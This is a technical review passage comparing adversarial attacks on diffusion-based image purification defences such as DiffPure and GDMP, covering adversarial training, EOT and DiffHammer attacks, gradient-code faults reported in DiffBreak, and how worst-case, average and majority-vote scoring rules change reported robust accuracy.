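Each training step first builds a perturbation through five updates. In each update, the diffusion model estimates the clean image from a noisy one in a single denoising step, a fixed classifier labels the estimate, and the gradient of the classifier's loss is used to adjust the perturbation. The diffusion model then trains to recover the clean image from a noisy version that contains the perturbation.

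Diffusion models expect Gaussian noise, and adversarial perturbations are not Gaussian. The team therefore draws a fresh set of Gaussian numbers and arranges them in the same order of size as the perturbation's values, so the largest perturbation value becomes the largest Gaussian number, and so on. If $\epsilon_\delta$ is the result, the training image is

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\left(\sqrt{1-\lambda_t^2}\;\epsilon + \lambda_t\,\epsilon_\delta\right)$$

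In this formula, $\lambda_t$ sets the adversarial share of the noise. It is about 0.09 at the noise level where DiffPure starts denoising, so ordinary noise still dominates.

ADDT raised DiffPure's accuracy from 55.96% to 62.11% against an attack of 20 rounds with ten runs, and from 48.93% to 55.76% against one of 200 rounds with 20 runs. The gain did not shrink under the longer attack, though it might have if ADDT had only made the gradients noisier. Purifiers trained with ADDT also did better than those without it when the attacker knew the noise, which is more direct evidence that they removed more of the perturbation.

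Training the DDPM purifier on perturbations guided by the classifier raised it to 51.46%. Further training on ordinary images left it at 47.27%, and training on perturbations chosen to maximise pixel error left it at 46.97%, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

ADDT helped less in two other tests. Under the team's repaired version of AutoAttack, it raised DiffPure's accuracy only from 56.25% to 58.20%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, it raised accuracy under the longer attack from 35.31% to 35.83%, too little to distinguish from chance on about a thousand images. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger images may require a larger model and more data.

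### Whether secrecy counts as robustness

Yuezhang and Wei agree that most of the measured accuracy comes from noise the attacker doesn't know, but they call this gradient masking and reserve the term "bona fide robustness" for the accuracy that remains when the attacker knows the noise. They consider EOT a transfer attack, because the attacker optimises an input against an average of many purifications, but the input is then purified only once.

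That description is accurate, but the true gap is still real. An attacker who has to choose an image before the defence draws its noise can do no better than maximise the expected damage. Athalye and colleagues justified EOT in 2018 on the grounds that the average gradient is the gradient of the average outcome. It is therefore the correct gradient for this attacker's problem. Unlike sampling error, which is a flaw in the attack, the true gap limits what the attacker can achieve. But the limit holds only if the noise stays secret, the defence draws it afresh each time, and the attacker gets one attempt.

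The last condition is easy to break. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. If the defence labels the image correctly with probability $p$ each time, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. An image with a 90% chance of correct classification has only a 35% chance of being classified correctly ten times in a row. A deterministic defence gives the same answer every time, so repetition gains the attacker nothing. Some later evaluations of purifiers count an attack as successful if any of the repeated attempts is misclassified.

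Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, for example by using the same seed for every image. But under white-box rules the attacker knows a fixed seed because it is part of the defence. The DDPM purifier's robust accuracy was only 16.80% in this deterministic white-box test. Drawing new noise each time avoids revealing the noise in advance, but it gives an attacker who tries repeatedly more chances to succeed.

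A fixed seed looked much safer in their own experiment. DiffPure scored 67% with one fixed seed, 83% when it alternated between two and 88% when fully random, so they concluded that most of its robustness came from deterministic denoising. However, they attacked it using DiffPure's published code and APGD from AutoAttack. This attack left the fully random version close to its accuracy on clean images, so it was too weak to show where the robustness comes from. They also described the initial noise as DiffPure's only random element, overlooking the noise in its denoising steps.

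Gao and colleagues object more generally that random preprocessing may appear to protect a classifier only because it makes the classifier less consistent. Their model has two equally common classes, labelled −1 and +1, and each input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution centred on its label. The undefended classifier returns the number's sign. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1 before classification.

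They measure robustness as the number of inputs the classifier gets right both before and after the attack, divided by the number it gets right before. The table gives the results for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can move each input by 1. The last column divides by the total number of inputs instead, as tests of DiffPure do.

| Version | Correct without attack | Share of those that survive | Correct under attack, of all inputs |
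|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 59% | 50% |
| Noise added | 71% | 70% | 50% |
| Noise added, classifier adjusted to it | 76% | 66% | 50% |
| Majority vote over many noisy copies | 84% | 59% | 50% |

Noise helps at first by Gao and colleagues' measure, but the benefit disappears as the classifier adapts to it. They prove that this trade-off always holds in their model. The noise never helped in this example when measured over all inputs, though. It only caused mistakes on clean inputs, which left the attacker fewer correct answers to overturn.

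Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern with real images. Classifiers that had not adapted to the noise were hard to attack but inaccurate, and training them on noisy images made the attacks much more effective. A diffusion purifier might follow this pattern, because its denoising steps undo the noise that confuses the classifier. Gao and colleagues did not attack DiffPure because they said it would take too much computation.

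However, their model cannot represent the mechanism that Liu and colleagues propose. An attacker can change only one number, so the most damaging direction is towards the other class for every draw of noise. A true gap can arise only when the worst direction differs between draws, as it can in an image with thousands of colour values. The model therefore shows that randomness need not protect a classifier, but randomness may still partly protect DiffPure.

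Randomness can also give a provable guarantee if the defence takes a vote. Randomised smoothing adds separate Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least $p$, above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change which label is most likely. With $\sigma$ = 0.25, $p$ = 0.99 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers lengths up to about 0.58, while a CIFAR-10 perturbation within the 8/255 limit can be up to 1.74 long. Yuezhang and Wei note that two other teams obtained such guarantees by using a diffusion model to denoise each copy before classification. The guarantee doesn't cover standard DiffPure, which purifies and classifies an image only once. As Lucas and colleagues point out, it also fails if the defence reuses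 noise that the attacker knows.

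## One purification, ten attempts or a majority vote: how scoring changes the result

Diffusion purification adds random noise, so a classifier may get the same attacked image right after one purification and wrong after another. Robust accuracy therefore depends on the rule used to score these results, and the rule can matter more than the attack. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported robust accuracies of 42.54% and 22.66% for DiffPure under the same attack, using two different scoring rules.

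### The scores and their formulas

Suppose a tester attacks $S$ images and purifies each attacked image $N$ times, with new noise each time. Let $A_i^{(j)}$ be 1 if the classifier gives the wrong label after purification $i$ of image $j$, and 0 if it gives the right one. Single-purification accuracy uses one draw per image:

$$R_{\text{single}} = 1 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} A_1^{(j)}$$

Average robustness uses all the draws and counts each one equally:

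$$R_{\text{avg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i^{(j)}$$

Worst-case robustness counts an image as lost if any of its $N$ purifications fails:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = 1 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\max_{i} A_i^{(j)}$$

Majority-vote robustness, which Kassis and colleagues added in 2024, compares the correct label $y_j$ with the most common label $c_j$ among the $N$ purifications:

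$$R_{\text{vote}} = 1 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\mathbb{1}\left[c_j \neq y_j\right]$$

Kassis and colleagues attribute another rule to *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. The tester purifies only the final attacked image, 20 times, and counts the attack as successful if any of those attempts fails. This is worst-case robustness with $N$ = 20.

The attribution is doubtful. Liu and colleagues reported about 56% for DiffPure. With a similar attack, Wang, Fu and colleagues measured 53% on average and 31% in the worst case over ten draws. The 56% is close to that average, so it looks like a single-purification score. The number 20 may come from Liu and colleagues' repaired AutoAttack, which purifies each candidate image 20 times.

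Two hypothetical attacked images show how much the scoring rules can differ. The defence fails in 10% of draws on the first image and in 60% on the second. The table gives the chance that it withstands the attack under each rule.

| Rule | Fails in 10% of draws | Fails in 60% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| One purification | 90% | 40% |
| No failure in 10 | 35% | 0.01% |
| No failure in 20 | 12% | practically 0% |
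| Majority vote of 10 | 99.99% | 37% |

The first three rows are powers of the chance of a correct answer, such as $0.9^{10}$ = 0.35. For the vote, the defence withstands the attack if at most five of the ten purifications fail:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{10}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{10-k} \approx 0.37$$

This calculation counts a 5–5 tie as a success for the defence, because Kassis and colleagues require an attack to fool more than half of the copies. The 60% image produces a tie about one time in five, so counting ties as failures would lower the defence's success rate on it from 37% to 17%. The calculation also assumes that all the wrong votes go to the same class. If they are spread over several classes, the correct label can win with fewer than half the votes.

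The rules can also rank defences differently. Suppose that one purifier always gets the same 60% of attacked images right and the rest wrong, while another has a 60% chance of getting any image right on each draw. Both have a single-purification accuracy of 60%. The first also scores 60% in the worst case over ten draws and with a majority vote of ten, while the second scores 0.6% in the worst case and 83% with the vote.

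### Which score fits which system

Single-purification accuracy suits a system that gives the attacker one attempt. Kassis and colleagues call it statistically invalid because one draw isn't enough to estimate how often an image is misclassified. That is true for each image, but over hundreds of images the score is an unbiased estimate of how often the attacker's single attempt will fail. Average robustness estimates the same quantity with less noise. Kassis and colleagues also object that a few fragile images can dominate the average, but in a test of $S$ images, each can lower it by at most $1/S$, the same as in ordinary accuracy.

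Worst-case robustness suits a login with a limited number of attempts, because an attacker who has an adversarial image can resubmit it without knowing anything more about the model. Lucas and colleagues made this argument and named the effect the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. Wang, Fu and colleagues give the example of a laboratory door with face recognition that allows five attempts. One success is enough to get in, so the tester should set $N$ to at least five.

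They prove that fewer purifications than attempts are not enough. A tester who sees $n$ failures in $N$ purifications can estimate an image's chance of withstanding $M$ attempts without bias only if $N$ is at least $M$, and the best unbiased estimate is

$$\binom{N-M}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

With one failure in ten purifications and five permitted attempts, the formula gives 50%, which is the chance that five of the ten results, picked at random, leave out the failure. The more obvious estimate, $0.9^5$, gives 59%. The error is larger with only one purification per image. An image that fails in 10% of draws would then score 90% on average, although it withstands five attempts only 59% of the time.

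Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier attempts, so an attacker can retry without limit. No fixed $N$ is then strict enough, because any image that the defence sometimes misclassifies will eventually get through. If the defence misclassifies an image in 1% of draws, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts.

A system that can run many purifications per image can take a majority vote, which makes rare failures much less likely to change the result. Du and colleagues use a related score, based on the average prediction over 50 purifications. But the result of a vote is still random, so an attacker can also benefit from resubmitting an image. If an attacked image is misclassified in 40% of purifications, a majority vote of ten will misclassify it about 17% of the time, which gives the attacker an 84% chance of at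 least one success in ten submissions. With 100 purifications per vote, that chance falls to about 15%.

Lucas and colleagues measured this effect on randomised smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the predictions into votes of different sizes. Even with 100 copies per vote, accuracy under repeated attempts fell below that of a version that reused the same noise every time.

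A vote also has to average over the purifier's own randomness. Wang, Fu and colleagues tested DiffSmooth, which purifies an image in a single step, adds noise to several copies of the result and takes a vote over them. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, its robustness was 63.18% on average but only 42.58% in the worst case over ten draws. The vote averages over only the noise added after purification, so the noise drawn by the purifier can still change the answer from one submission to the next.

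### DiffHammer's objection to averaging gradients

Wang, Fu and colleagues also proposed an attack, DiffHammer, at NeurIPS 2024. It is based on their claim that EOT has a fault, which they call the gradient dilemma, that more runs cannot fix. They divide a purifier's possible noise draws into two sets. $S_1$ is the largest set that a single perturbation can defeat, and $S_0$ contains all the other draws. EOT averages the gradients from both sets, so those from $S_0$ can cancel the ones that would lead to a successful attack on $S_1$.

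A perturbation $r$ with only one value shows how this could happen. Suppose that half of the draws fail when $r$ is above 0.5 and have the loss $-(r-1)^2$, while the other half fail when $r$ is below −0.5 and have the loss $-(r+1)^2$. The average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(r-1)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(r+1)^2 = -(r^2+1)$$

This is highest at $r$ = 0, where no draw fails. An attacker who ignored half the draws and moved to $r$ = 1 would succeed half the time, even though the average loss is worse there.

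The problem in this example is averaging the loss, which is only a proxy for the attacker's goal of misclassification. An attacker who could directly maximise the chance of misclassification would choose $r$ = 1 or −1. DiffHammer is designed to approximate that goal more closely, so it is consistent with the principle that an attacker who cannot see the noise should maximise expected damage.

Wang, Fu and colleagues prove a more general result for two groups of draws, $A$ and $B$, whose losses $L_A$ and $L_B$ each have a single peak, at $r_A$ and $r_B$. They show that EOT does worse than an attack on one group if

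$$\|r_A - r_B\|^2 \ge \frac{8}{m}\max\{P(A)L_A(r_A),\;P(B)L_B(r_B)\}$$

Here $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the probabilities of the two groups, and $m$ measures how sharply the losses fall away from their peaks. However, the proof compares EOT's loss over both groups with the other attack's loss on its chosen group alone. It shows that averaging can fail in this way, but not how often it does in a real purifier.

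Their evidence from real purifiers is less direct. They sorted gradients into $S_0$ and $S_1$ with their own algorithm and found that the two sets pointed in different directions. They also found that EOT attacks often became less effective from one round to the next. In a toy model where one class had two separate clusters, the noise determined which cluster the purifier pulled an image towards, and so which perturbation would work. They suggest that something similar happens when an attacker tries to turn a cat into a dog, because there are many breeds of dog to aim for. But they say the causes of the dilemma are not fully understood.

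They also report that 46.3% of attacked images failed against DiffPure in some of the ten draws but not all. This is good evidence that repeated attempts matter, but weak evidence for the dilemma, because a perturbation that points in a good direction for every draw but is slightly too small would also fail only some of the time.

### How the attack works

In each round, DiffHammer looks for the draws that one perturbation could defeat together and gives their gradients more weight:

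1. Purify the current image ten times. For each result, compute the loss $L_i$ and its gradient $g_i$ with respect to the purified image, which requires a backward pass through the classifier only.
2. Find one shift $\Delta$ that would fool the classifier on as many of the purified images as possible. To do this, maximise the sum of $\sigma(L_i + \Delta^{\top}g_i)$, where $\sigma$ converts a loss into a value between 0 and 1.
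3. Give each draw the weight $w_i = \sigma(L_i + \Delta^{\top}g_i)$, an estimate of the probability that it belongs to $S_1$.
4. Combine the gradients into one weighted average, $\tilde g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i g_i$.
5. Choose the purification whose own gradient would do the most damage across all ten, and pass $\tilde g$ backwards through that purification alone.
6. Blend the result with the gradient from the previous round and give it to APGD, which updates the image.

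The method is a form of expectation maximisation, a standard statistical technique that alternates between estimating which group each observation belongs to and improving the solution for that group. If every draw had the same weakness, all the weights would be equal and the attack would be the same as ordinary EOT.

Wang, Fu and colleagues call the fifth step gradient grafting. If $\hat\phi$ is the chosen purification, the final gradient is

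$$g = \left(\frac{\partial\hat\phi}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\tilde g$$

Ordinary EOT differentiates all ten purifications, DiffHammer differentiates one and uses that derivative to approximate the others, and BPDA differentiates none. On DiffPure, differentiating all ten instead of one lowered average robustness by 3.5 points but took about ten times as long. Differentiating none raised average robustness by 27 points. The attack therefore still depended on differentiating the purifier, no matter how well it chose among the draws.

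The ten purifications at the start of each round also score the image from the previous round. Wang, Fu and colleagues call this in-loop $N$-evaluation. It requires almost no extra computation. The noise is new, so the attacker has not optimised the image against it.

However, their algorithm returns the lowest score from any round instead of the score of the final image. As the algorithm is written, an image that fails in only 1% of draws would almost certainly fail at least once in the 1,500 purifications over 150 rounds, and so count as a failure in the worst-case score. Purifying the chosen image again with new noise would remove this bias.

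### The original results

The main tests used 512 CIFAR-10 images, a WideResNet-70-16 classifier and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each attack had up to 150 rounds split over three restarts. To save time, Wang, Fu and colleagues ran DiffPure with 20 denoising steps instead of 100 and attacked it through a surrogate with ten steps. Kassis and colleagues later found an error in how the code computed the surrogate's gradients.

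| Attack | DiffPure, average | DiffPure, worst of 10 | GDMP, average | GDMP, worst of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% | 93.26% | 83.79% |
| BPDA with EOT | 70.74% | 36.72% | 80.57% | 51.95% |
| DiffAttack | 57.60% | 33.79% | 52.83% | 37.70% |
| PGD with EOT | 52.73% | 31.05% | 49.41% | 36.91% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% | 41.64% | 27.54% |

Kassis and colleagues reprinted the two worst-case figures for PGD the wrong way round, so they list 36.91% for DiffPure and 31.05% for GDMP.

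DiffHammer was the strongest attack in every column. It came close to the best result on DiffPure within 20 rounds, while PGD took 112 rounds to get that close on the worst-case score and never got that close on the average score.

The first row shows that worst-case robustness also counts errors that no attack caused. Someone who submitted ordinary photographs to DiffPure ten times each would get at least one wrong label for 23% of them. If every photograph had the same 9% chance of failing on each attempt, the figure would be 61%, so the errors are concentrated on a minority of difficult photographs. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, DiffPure's accuracy without any attack fell from 53.18% on average to 26.52% in the worst case.

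### How much of the drop came from the score

DiffPure's result on CIFAR-10 falls from 52.73% under PGD with average scoring to 22.66% under DiffHammer with worst-case scoring. Both the attack and the scoring change, but their effects can be separated using the table. If the attack is changed first, it accounts for 10.2 points of the drop and the scoring for 19.9. If the scoring is changed first, it accounts for 21.7 points and the attack for 8.4. In either order, about two-thirds of the drop comes from the scoring.

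The next table repeats the calculation for both purifiers and for ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, with a limit of 4/255. The ranges cover both orders.

| Test | PGD, average | DiffHammer, worst of 10 | Points due to the score | Points due to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 52.73% | 22.66% | 19.9–21.7 | 8.4–10.2 |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 49.41% | 27.54% | 12.5–14.1 | 7.8–9.4 |
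| DiffPure, ImageNette | 54.30% | 31.25% | 7.1–7.4 | 15.6–15.9 |
| GDMP, ImageNette | 48.28% | 28.91% | 5.1–10.0 | 9.4–14.3 |

On ImageNette, the choice of attack mattered more than the scoring method for DiffPure, and probably for GDMP too. DiffPure used half as much noise there, and its predictions varied less between purifications of the same image. Without an attack, its average accuracy was 97.03% and its worst-case accuracy was 95.31%. Extra attempts make little difference when most images are either always or never misclassified.

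The attack's share on CIFAR-10 may also overstate the benefit of selecting draws. PGD left DiffPure at 52.73% in these tests, but *ADBM*'s longer PGD attack with exact gradients had already lowered it to 45.83% with the same type of classifier. *ADBM* scored each finished image once, so the comparable figure for DiffHammer is its average of 42.54%, only about three points lower. The widely quoted 22.66% uses a different score, which makes the improvement look much larger.

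The results of DMI, an older attack that combines random image transformations with momentum, are further evidence. DMI does not select draws, yet it reduced DiffPure's average robustness to 45.64%, closing seven of the ten points between PGD and DiffHammer. Selection could help even less against a third purifier, which changes the image to make it more probable under the diffusion model. PGD reduced that purifier's average robustness to 17.99%, and DiffHammer reduced it to 16.15%.

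Worst-case scoring can also hide a poor gradient. On DiffPure, BPDA was 18 points weaker than PGD on the average score but less than six points weaker in the worst case. The adjoint method left 58.61% average robustness, six points more than PGD, but 32.03% worst-case robustness, only one point more. An image that fails occasionally under a weak attack counts the same in the worst-case score as one that fails every time under a strong attack. A low worst-case figure is therefore poor evidence that the attack used good gradients.

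The choice of score matters most when comparing purifiers with deterministic defences, whose scores don't change with repeated attempts. Wang, Fu and colleagues placed DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier that had 60.0% robust accuracy on its own. Under the DiffHammer attack, the combination had 53.65% robust accuracy on average and 35.55% in the worst case over ten draws. Adding the purifier therefore lowered robustness by about six points against an attacker with one attempt and 24 points against one with ten. DiffHammer had no advantage over BPDA in this test, so the gap came from the number of attempts.

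## DiffBreak (2025): errors inside the exact-gradient code

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the backward pass repeats the forward computation exactly. Kassis and colleagues, who posted *DiffBreak* in November 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS in 2025, argue that every earlier checkpointing attack on diffusion purifiers got some part of this wrong. Their paper comes with a software toolkit, also called DiffBreak, and a module called DiffGrad that computes gradients through a purifier. They attribute purification's reputation for robustness to faulty gradients and to scores based on a single purification, and report that its robustness collapses once a tester corrects both.

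They list five faults. For three of them, they computed the gradient for a CIFAR-10 image with and without the fault and reported the relative error:

$$g_e = \frac{\|g_{\text{fixed}} - g_{\text{faulty}}\|}{\|g_{\text{fixed}}\|}$$

A faulty gradient can have a relative error of 100% and still give PGD the correct update. If it is exactly twice the correct gradient, all its signs are right, and PGD uses only the signs. If the two gradients have the same length, an error of 100% means they are 60 degrees apart, so they still point broadly the same way. Two perpendicular gradients of equal length would have an error of 141%, although Kassis and colleagues describe an error of 100% as nearly orthogonal.

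### Too few runs and rounded times

One fault is a choice of setting rather than a coding error. Most earlier attacks averaged the gradient over 10 or 20 purification runs per round. Kassis and colleagues tested several numbers of runs on one image, computing the average 20 times for each number and measuring the spread of the 20 results. The spread fell steeply at first and levelled off at around 64 runs. They recommend at least 64 runs where accuracy matters and consider 10 workable where computing time is short.

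Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so 64 is not a special number. Going from ten runs to 64 removes about 60% of the error, and going from 64 to 128 removes about 30% of what is left.

More precise gradients don't necessarily make a stronger attack, since PGD also averages over its rounds. *ADBM* found no gain from increasing the number of runs from 20 to 40, and the DiffBreak results suggest the same. With ten runs per round, DiffPure's worst-case robustness over ten purifications was 17.19%. With 128 runs per round, it was 17.58% over 128 purifications, even though checking more purifications gave far more chances to find a failure.

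The team could do 128 runs because DiffGrad purifies all the copies of an image at once. On an A100, computing one averaged gradient took about 53 seconds. Purifying the copies one at a time, at 17 seconds each, would have taken 36 minutes.

Another fault concerns the noise level $t$, which the diffusion network needs as an input at every step. Many purifiers use torchsde, a library for solving stochastic differential equations, which converts the starting time into a PyTorch tensor and subtracts each step from it. Checkpointing code that repeats the steps separately may keep $t$ as an ordinary number, which rounds differently, so the network receives slightly different noise levels in the forward and backward passes. In the team's test, the relative gradient error passed 90% at $t^*$ = 0.03 and reached about 100% at DiffPure's setting of 0.1.

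Rounding alone seems unlikely to do so much damage. Over 100 steps, the two versions of $t$ should differ by a few millionths at most, while a single denoising step is 0.001 long. Checkpointing also reloads the saved image before each step, so errors in the image can't build up. The mismatch may have had a larger side effect, such as an extra or missing step, but the paper attributes the error only to accumulated rounding.

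Nor does the paper establish which earlier attacks had this fault. It says that several of them "likely" used torchsde.

### Noise and guidance

If the gradient code doesn't reproduce the purifier's noise, the gradient is wrong for guided purifiers such as GDMP, but not for DiffPure. DiffGrad stores a random seed for each purification and regenerates the noise from it.

DiffBreak measured a related effect in DiffPure. Nvidia's cuDNN library, which carries out the network's convolutions, may pick a different routine when it repeats a step, which changes the last digits of the result. The relative gradient error was 0.007%, which is too small to explain a weak attack. Forcing the library to use the same routine removed the error.

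The missing guidance gradients are a more serious matter. In GDMP, the attacked image $x_a$ enters the computation at the start and again at every step, through the pull towards the input. The full gradient has to include both routes:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;g_{t^*} + \sum_t \left(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_a}\right)^{\!\top} g_{t-1}$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at level $t$, and each derivative in the sum treats $x_t$ as fixed. The pull is itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives. By default, automatic differentiation software returns a gradient without a record of what it depended on, so it treats the pull as a constant unless the programmer requests that record.

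A squared distance makes it easy to see what goes missing. With $D = \|x_t - x_{a,t}\|^2$, the pull is

$$-2 s_t \Sigma\,(x_t - x_{a,t})$$

The pull's derivative with respect to $x_a$ is $2 s_t \Sigma\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which belongs in the sum above. Its derivative with respect to $x_t$ is $-2 s_t \Sigma$, which is needed to apply the chain rule from one step to the next. Code that treats the pull as a constant omits both derivatives.

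When the team tested this on GDMP at $t^*$ = 0.036, the level GDMP uses on CIFAR-10, the relative error exceeded 10,000 (not percent). The faulty gradient must therefore have been about 10,000 times as long as the correct one. The second omission could explain this. The pull dampens every change that passes through a step, and ignoring a damping of about 22% per step would inflate the gradient about 10,000-fold over 36 steps.

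Kassis and colleagues call the faulty gradient essentially meaningless for optimisation. But PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's components, and they did not report how many signs were wrong. They also say that no earlier attack included guidance gradients. That would include Lee and Kim's surrogate attack, which had already reduced GDMP's robust accuracy to about 24%, and an attack following a meaningless gradient could not have done so.

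### DiffHammer's mismatched steps

The last fault is specific to the DiffHammer code. Wang, Fu and colleagues intended to use Lee and Kim's surrogate, in which the attacker runs a chain with fewer, longer steps both forwards and backwards. According to Kassis and colleagues, who inspected the code in May 2025, it instead ran forwards in short steps, saved the images, and went backwards through them in long steps. Each derivative was therefore computed for a long step but used an image that short steps had produced. DiffHammer's backward steps were twice as long as its forward ones, which gave a relative error of about 100%.

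However, the team measured this error against a correctly implemented surrogate, which is also an approximation, so a gradient that differs from the surrogate's is not necessarily worse. For example, when the purifier that acts on a single number starts from 0.1 and takes four steps of 0.25, the exact derivative is 2.23. A correct surrogate with two steps of 0.5 gives 3.08. DiffHammer's faulty procedure multiplies the slopes of those longer steps at the saved values, 0.1 and 0.275, and gives 2.21 × 1.22, or about 2.69, which is closer to the exact derivative than the correct surrogate's result. A large neural network may behave differently.

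The team checked DiffGrad by confirming that every image recomputed in the backward pass matched the one saved in the forward pass. This check would reveal wrong noise, wrong times or a different convolution routine. It would not reveal missing guidance gradients, because code that ignores them still reproduces every image exactly, so the team relies on its derivation for those gradients.

### Results with a single purification

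These measurements show errors in the gradients, but not how much correcting them strengthens the attack. To measure that, Kassis and colleagues first used the usual scoring method, which purifies each finished adversarial image once. They attacked 256 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack and DiffGrad, using the smaller WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier. The table compares their results with two earlier attacks on the same type of classifier.

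| Attack | Rounds | Runs per round | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with surrogate gradients | 200 | 20 | 46.84% | 24.06% |
| DiffAttack | 100 | 20 | 46.88% | not reported |
| AutoAttack with DiffGrad | 10 | 128 | 48.05% | 19.53% |

The repaired gradients did not lower DiffPure's score. Lee and Kim reported a mean of 46.84% for the surrogate attack, with a spread of 1.44 points. Kassis and colleagues list this result as 48.28%, the sum of the two numbers, which would put their own attack slightly ahead.

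DiffGrad's attack used only ten rounds, so a longer one might have reduced accuracy further. Even so, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that earlier exact-gradient attacks on DiffPure followed badly wrong directions. On GDMP, accuracy was 4.5 points lower under DiffGrad's attack than under the surrogate attack. The gap could mean that guidance gradients help, but sampling error on a few hundred images could also produce it.

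The paper claims a much larger gain over *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, which it says reported 62.11% for DiffPure under exact gradients. That is 14 points above DiffGrad's result, and the paper cites the difference as confirmation that the older gradient code was faulty.

The figure 62.11% appears twice in the older study. In the main results, it is the accuracy of DiffPure after the extra adversarial training called ADDT, while plain DiffPure scores 55.96%. In an appendix, it is the accuracy of plain DiffPure under the original version of AutoAttack. Kassis and colleagues also used AutoAttack, so the appendix figure is legitimate to quote for plain DiffPure.

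But the appendix presents this figure as an example of an overestimate. Repairing AutoAttack lowered it to 56.25% without changing the gradients, and the study's longer PGD attack lowered it to 48.93%. Kassis and colleagues say they chose the best result from each earlier paper. The best result for an attack is the lowest accuracy, which would have been 48.93%, and their gain over that would have been less than one point.

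A second comparison with the same study uses two different scoring methods. Kassis and colleagues purified each finished image 20 times, counted the attack as successful if the defence failed even once, and obtained 30.86% for DiffPure and 10.55% for GDMP. They present these as improvements of 25 and 30 points under the older study's protocol. But the older study used its 20 evaluations only to choose among candidate images, not to score the defence. Its GDMP figure of 40.97% also comes from PGD with 20 rounds, not from the repaired AutoAttack. In the DiffHammer tests, moving from average to worst-case scoring lowered DiffPure's score by 22 points with the same PGD attack. The change in scoring could therefore account for most of the 25-point improvement.

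### Results over ten purifications

The lowest figures in *DiffBreak* come from stricter scoring. For these tests, Kassis and colleagues used the larger WideResNet-70-16 classifier and up to 100 rounds, with ten runs per round. They also rebuilt DiffAttack and DiffHammer with DiffGrad's gradients.

| Attack | DiffPure, worst of 10 | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, worst of 10 | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
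| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| AutoAttack, exact gradient | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| DiffAttack, exact gradient | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer, exact gradient | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

The majority-vote columns show the effect of the gradient most clearly, because the scoring method is the same in every row. Replacing BPDA with the exact gradient lowered DiffPure's score by 33 points and GDMP's by 37.

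The exact gradient's advantage over the surrogate was much smaller. A correctly implemented surrogate left DiffPure with 43.75% robust accuracy by majority vote, 4.3 points higher than the exact gradient did. *DiffBreak* calls this unequivocal proof that exact gradients are better, although the difference is only 11 images out of 256. *ADBM*'s result makes the difference more credible, since it was about five points lower than the surrogate attack's result with the same type of classifier.

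Kassis and colleagues also compare their worst-case figures with those in the DiffHammer paper, where DiffPure scored 31.05% and GDMP 36.91% under an ordinary attack. The new figures are 14 and 30 points lower, and Kassis and colleagues attribute the drop to correct gradients.

BPDA can be used to check that explanation, because it never differentiates the purifier and so cannot benefit from DiffGrad. Worst-case robustness under BPDA was also lower in the new tests, falling from 36.72% to 32.81% for DiffPure and from 51.95% to 27.73% for GDMP. Something other than the purifier's gradient must have caused those drops of 4 and 24 points. The two papers used different images and attack settings, and the DiffHammer tests also ran DiffPure with fewer denoising steps. If these differences affected the ordinary attack equally, then as a rough estimate, better gradients would account for about ten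 points on DiffPure and six on GDMP. For GDMP, that is a small part of the attack's apparent improvement.

The stopping rule also lowers the new scores. After every round, the tester purifies ten copies of the current image and ends the attack if it succeeds on any of them. Even a very rare failure of the defense is therefore likely to show up in some round, as in the DiffHammer tests.

A majority vote is less sensitive to luck but not immune. If an image fails in 30% of purifications, the chance that at least six copies out of ten fail in one round is

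$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.3^{k}\,0.7^{10-k} \approx 0.047$$

The chance that this happens at least once in 100 rounds is 99%. The attack would then count as a success, although the defence would withstand the same image 95% of the time.

In a test with one purification per round, DiffPure scored 35.16%, compared with the 45.83% that *ADBM* measured by purifying only finished images. The stopping rule might explain that gap of nearly 11 points. However, *DiffBreak* reports 35.16% for DiffPure and 8.59% for GDMP both in this test and in its test with 20 final purifications of each image. Two different tests are unlikely to agree exactly on both purifiers, so one of the descriptions may be wrong.

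Voting over more purified copies made the defence more robust. With 128 copies per vote, DiffPure's majority-vote robustness rose from 39.45% to 47.72%, and GDMP's from 16.8% to 32.81%, even though the attacker also averaged over 128 runs. Kassis and colleagues recommend voting as the normal way to use a purifier. On an A100, purifying one copy took 5.3 seconds, purifying ten together took 6.5 seconds, and purifying 128 took 26.5 seconds.

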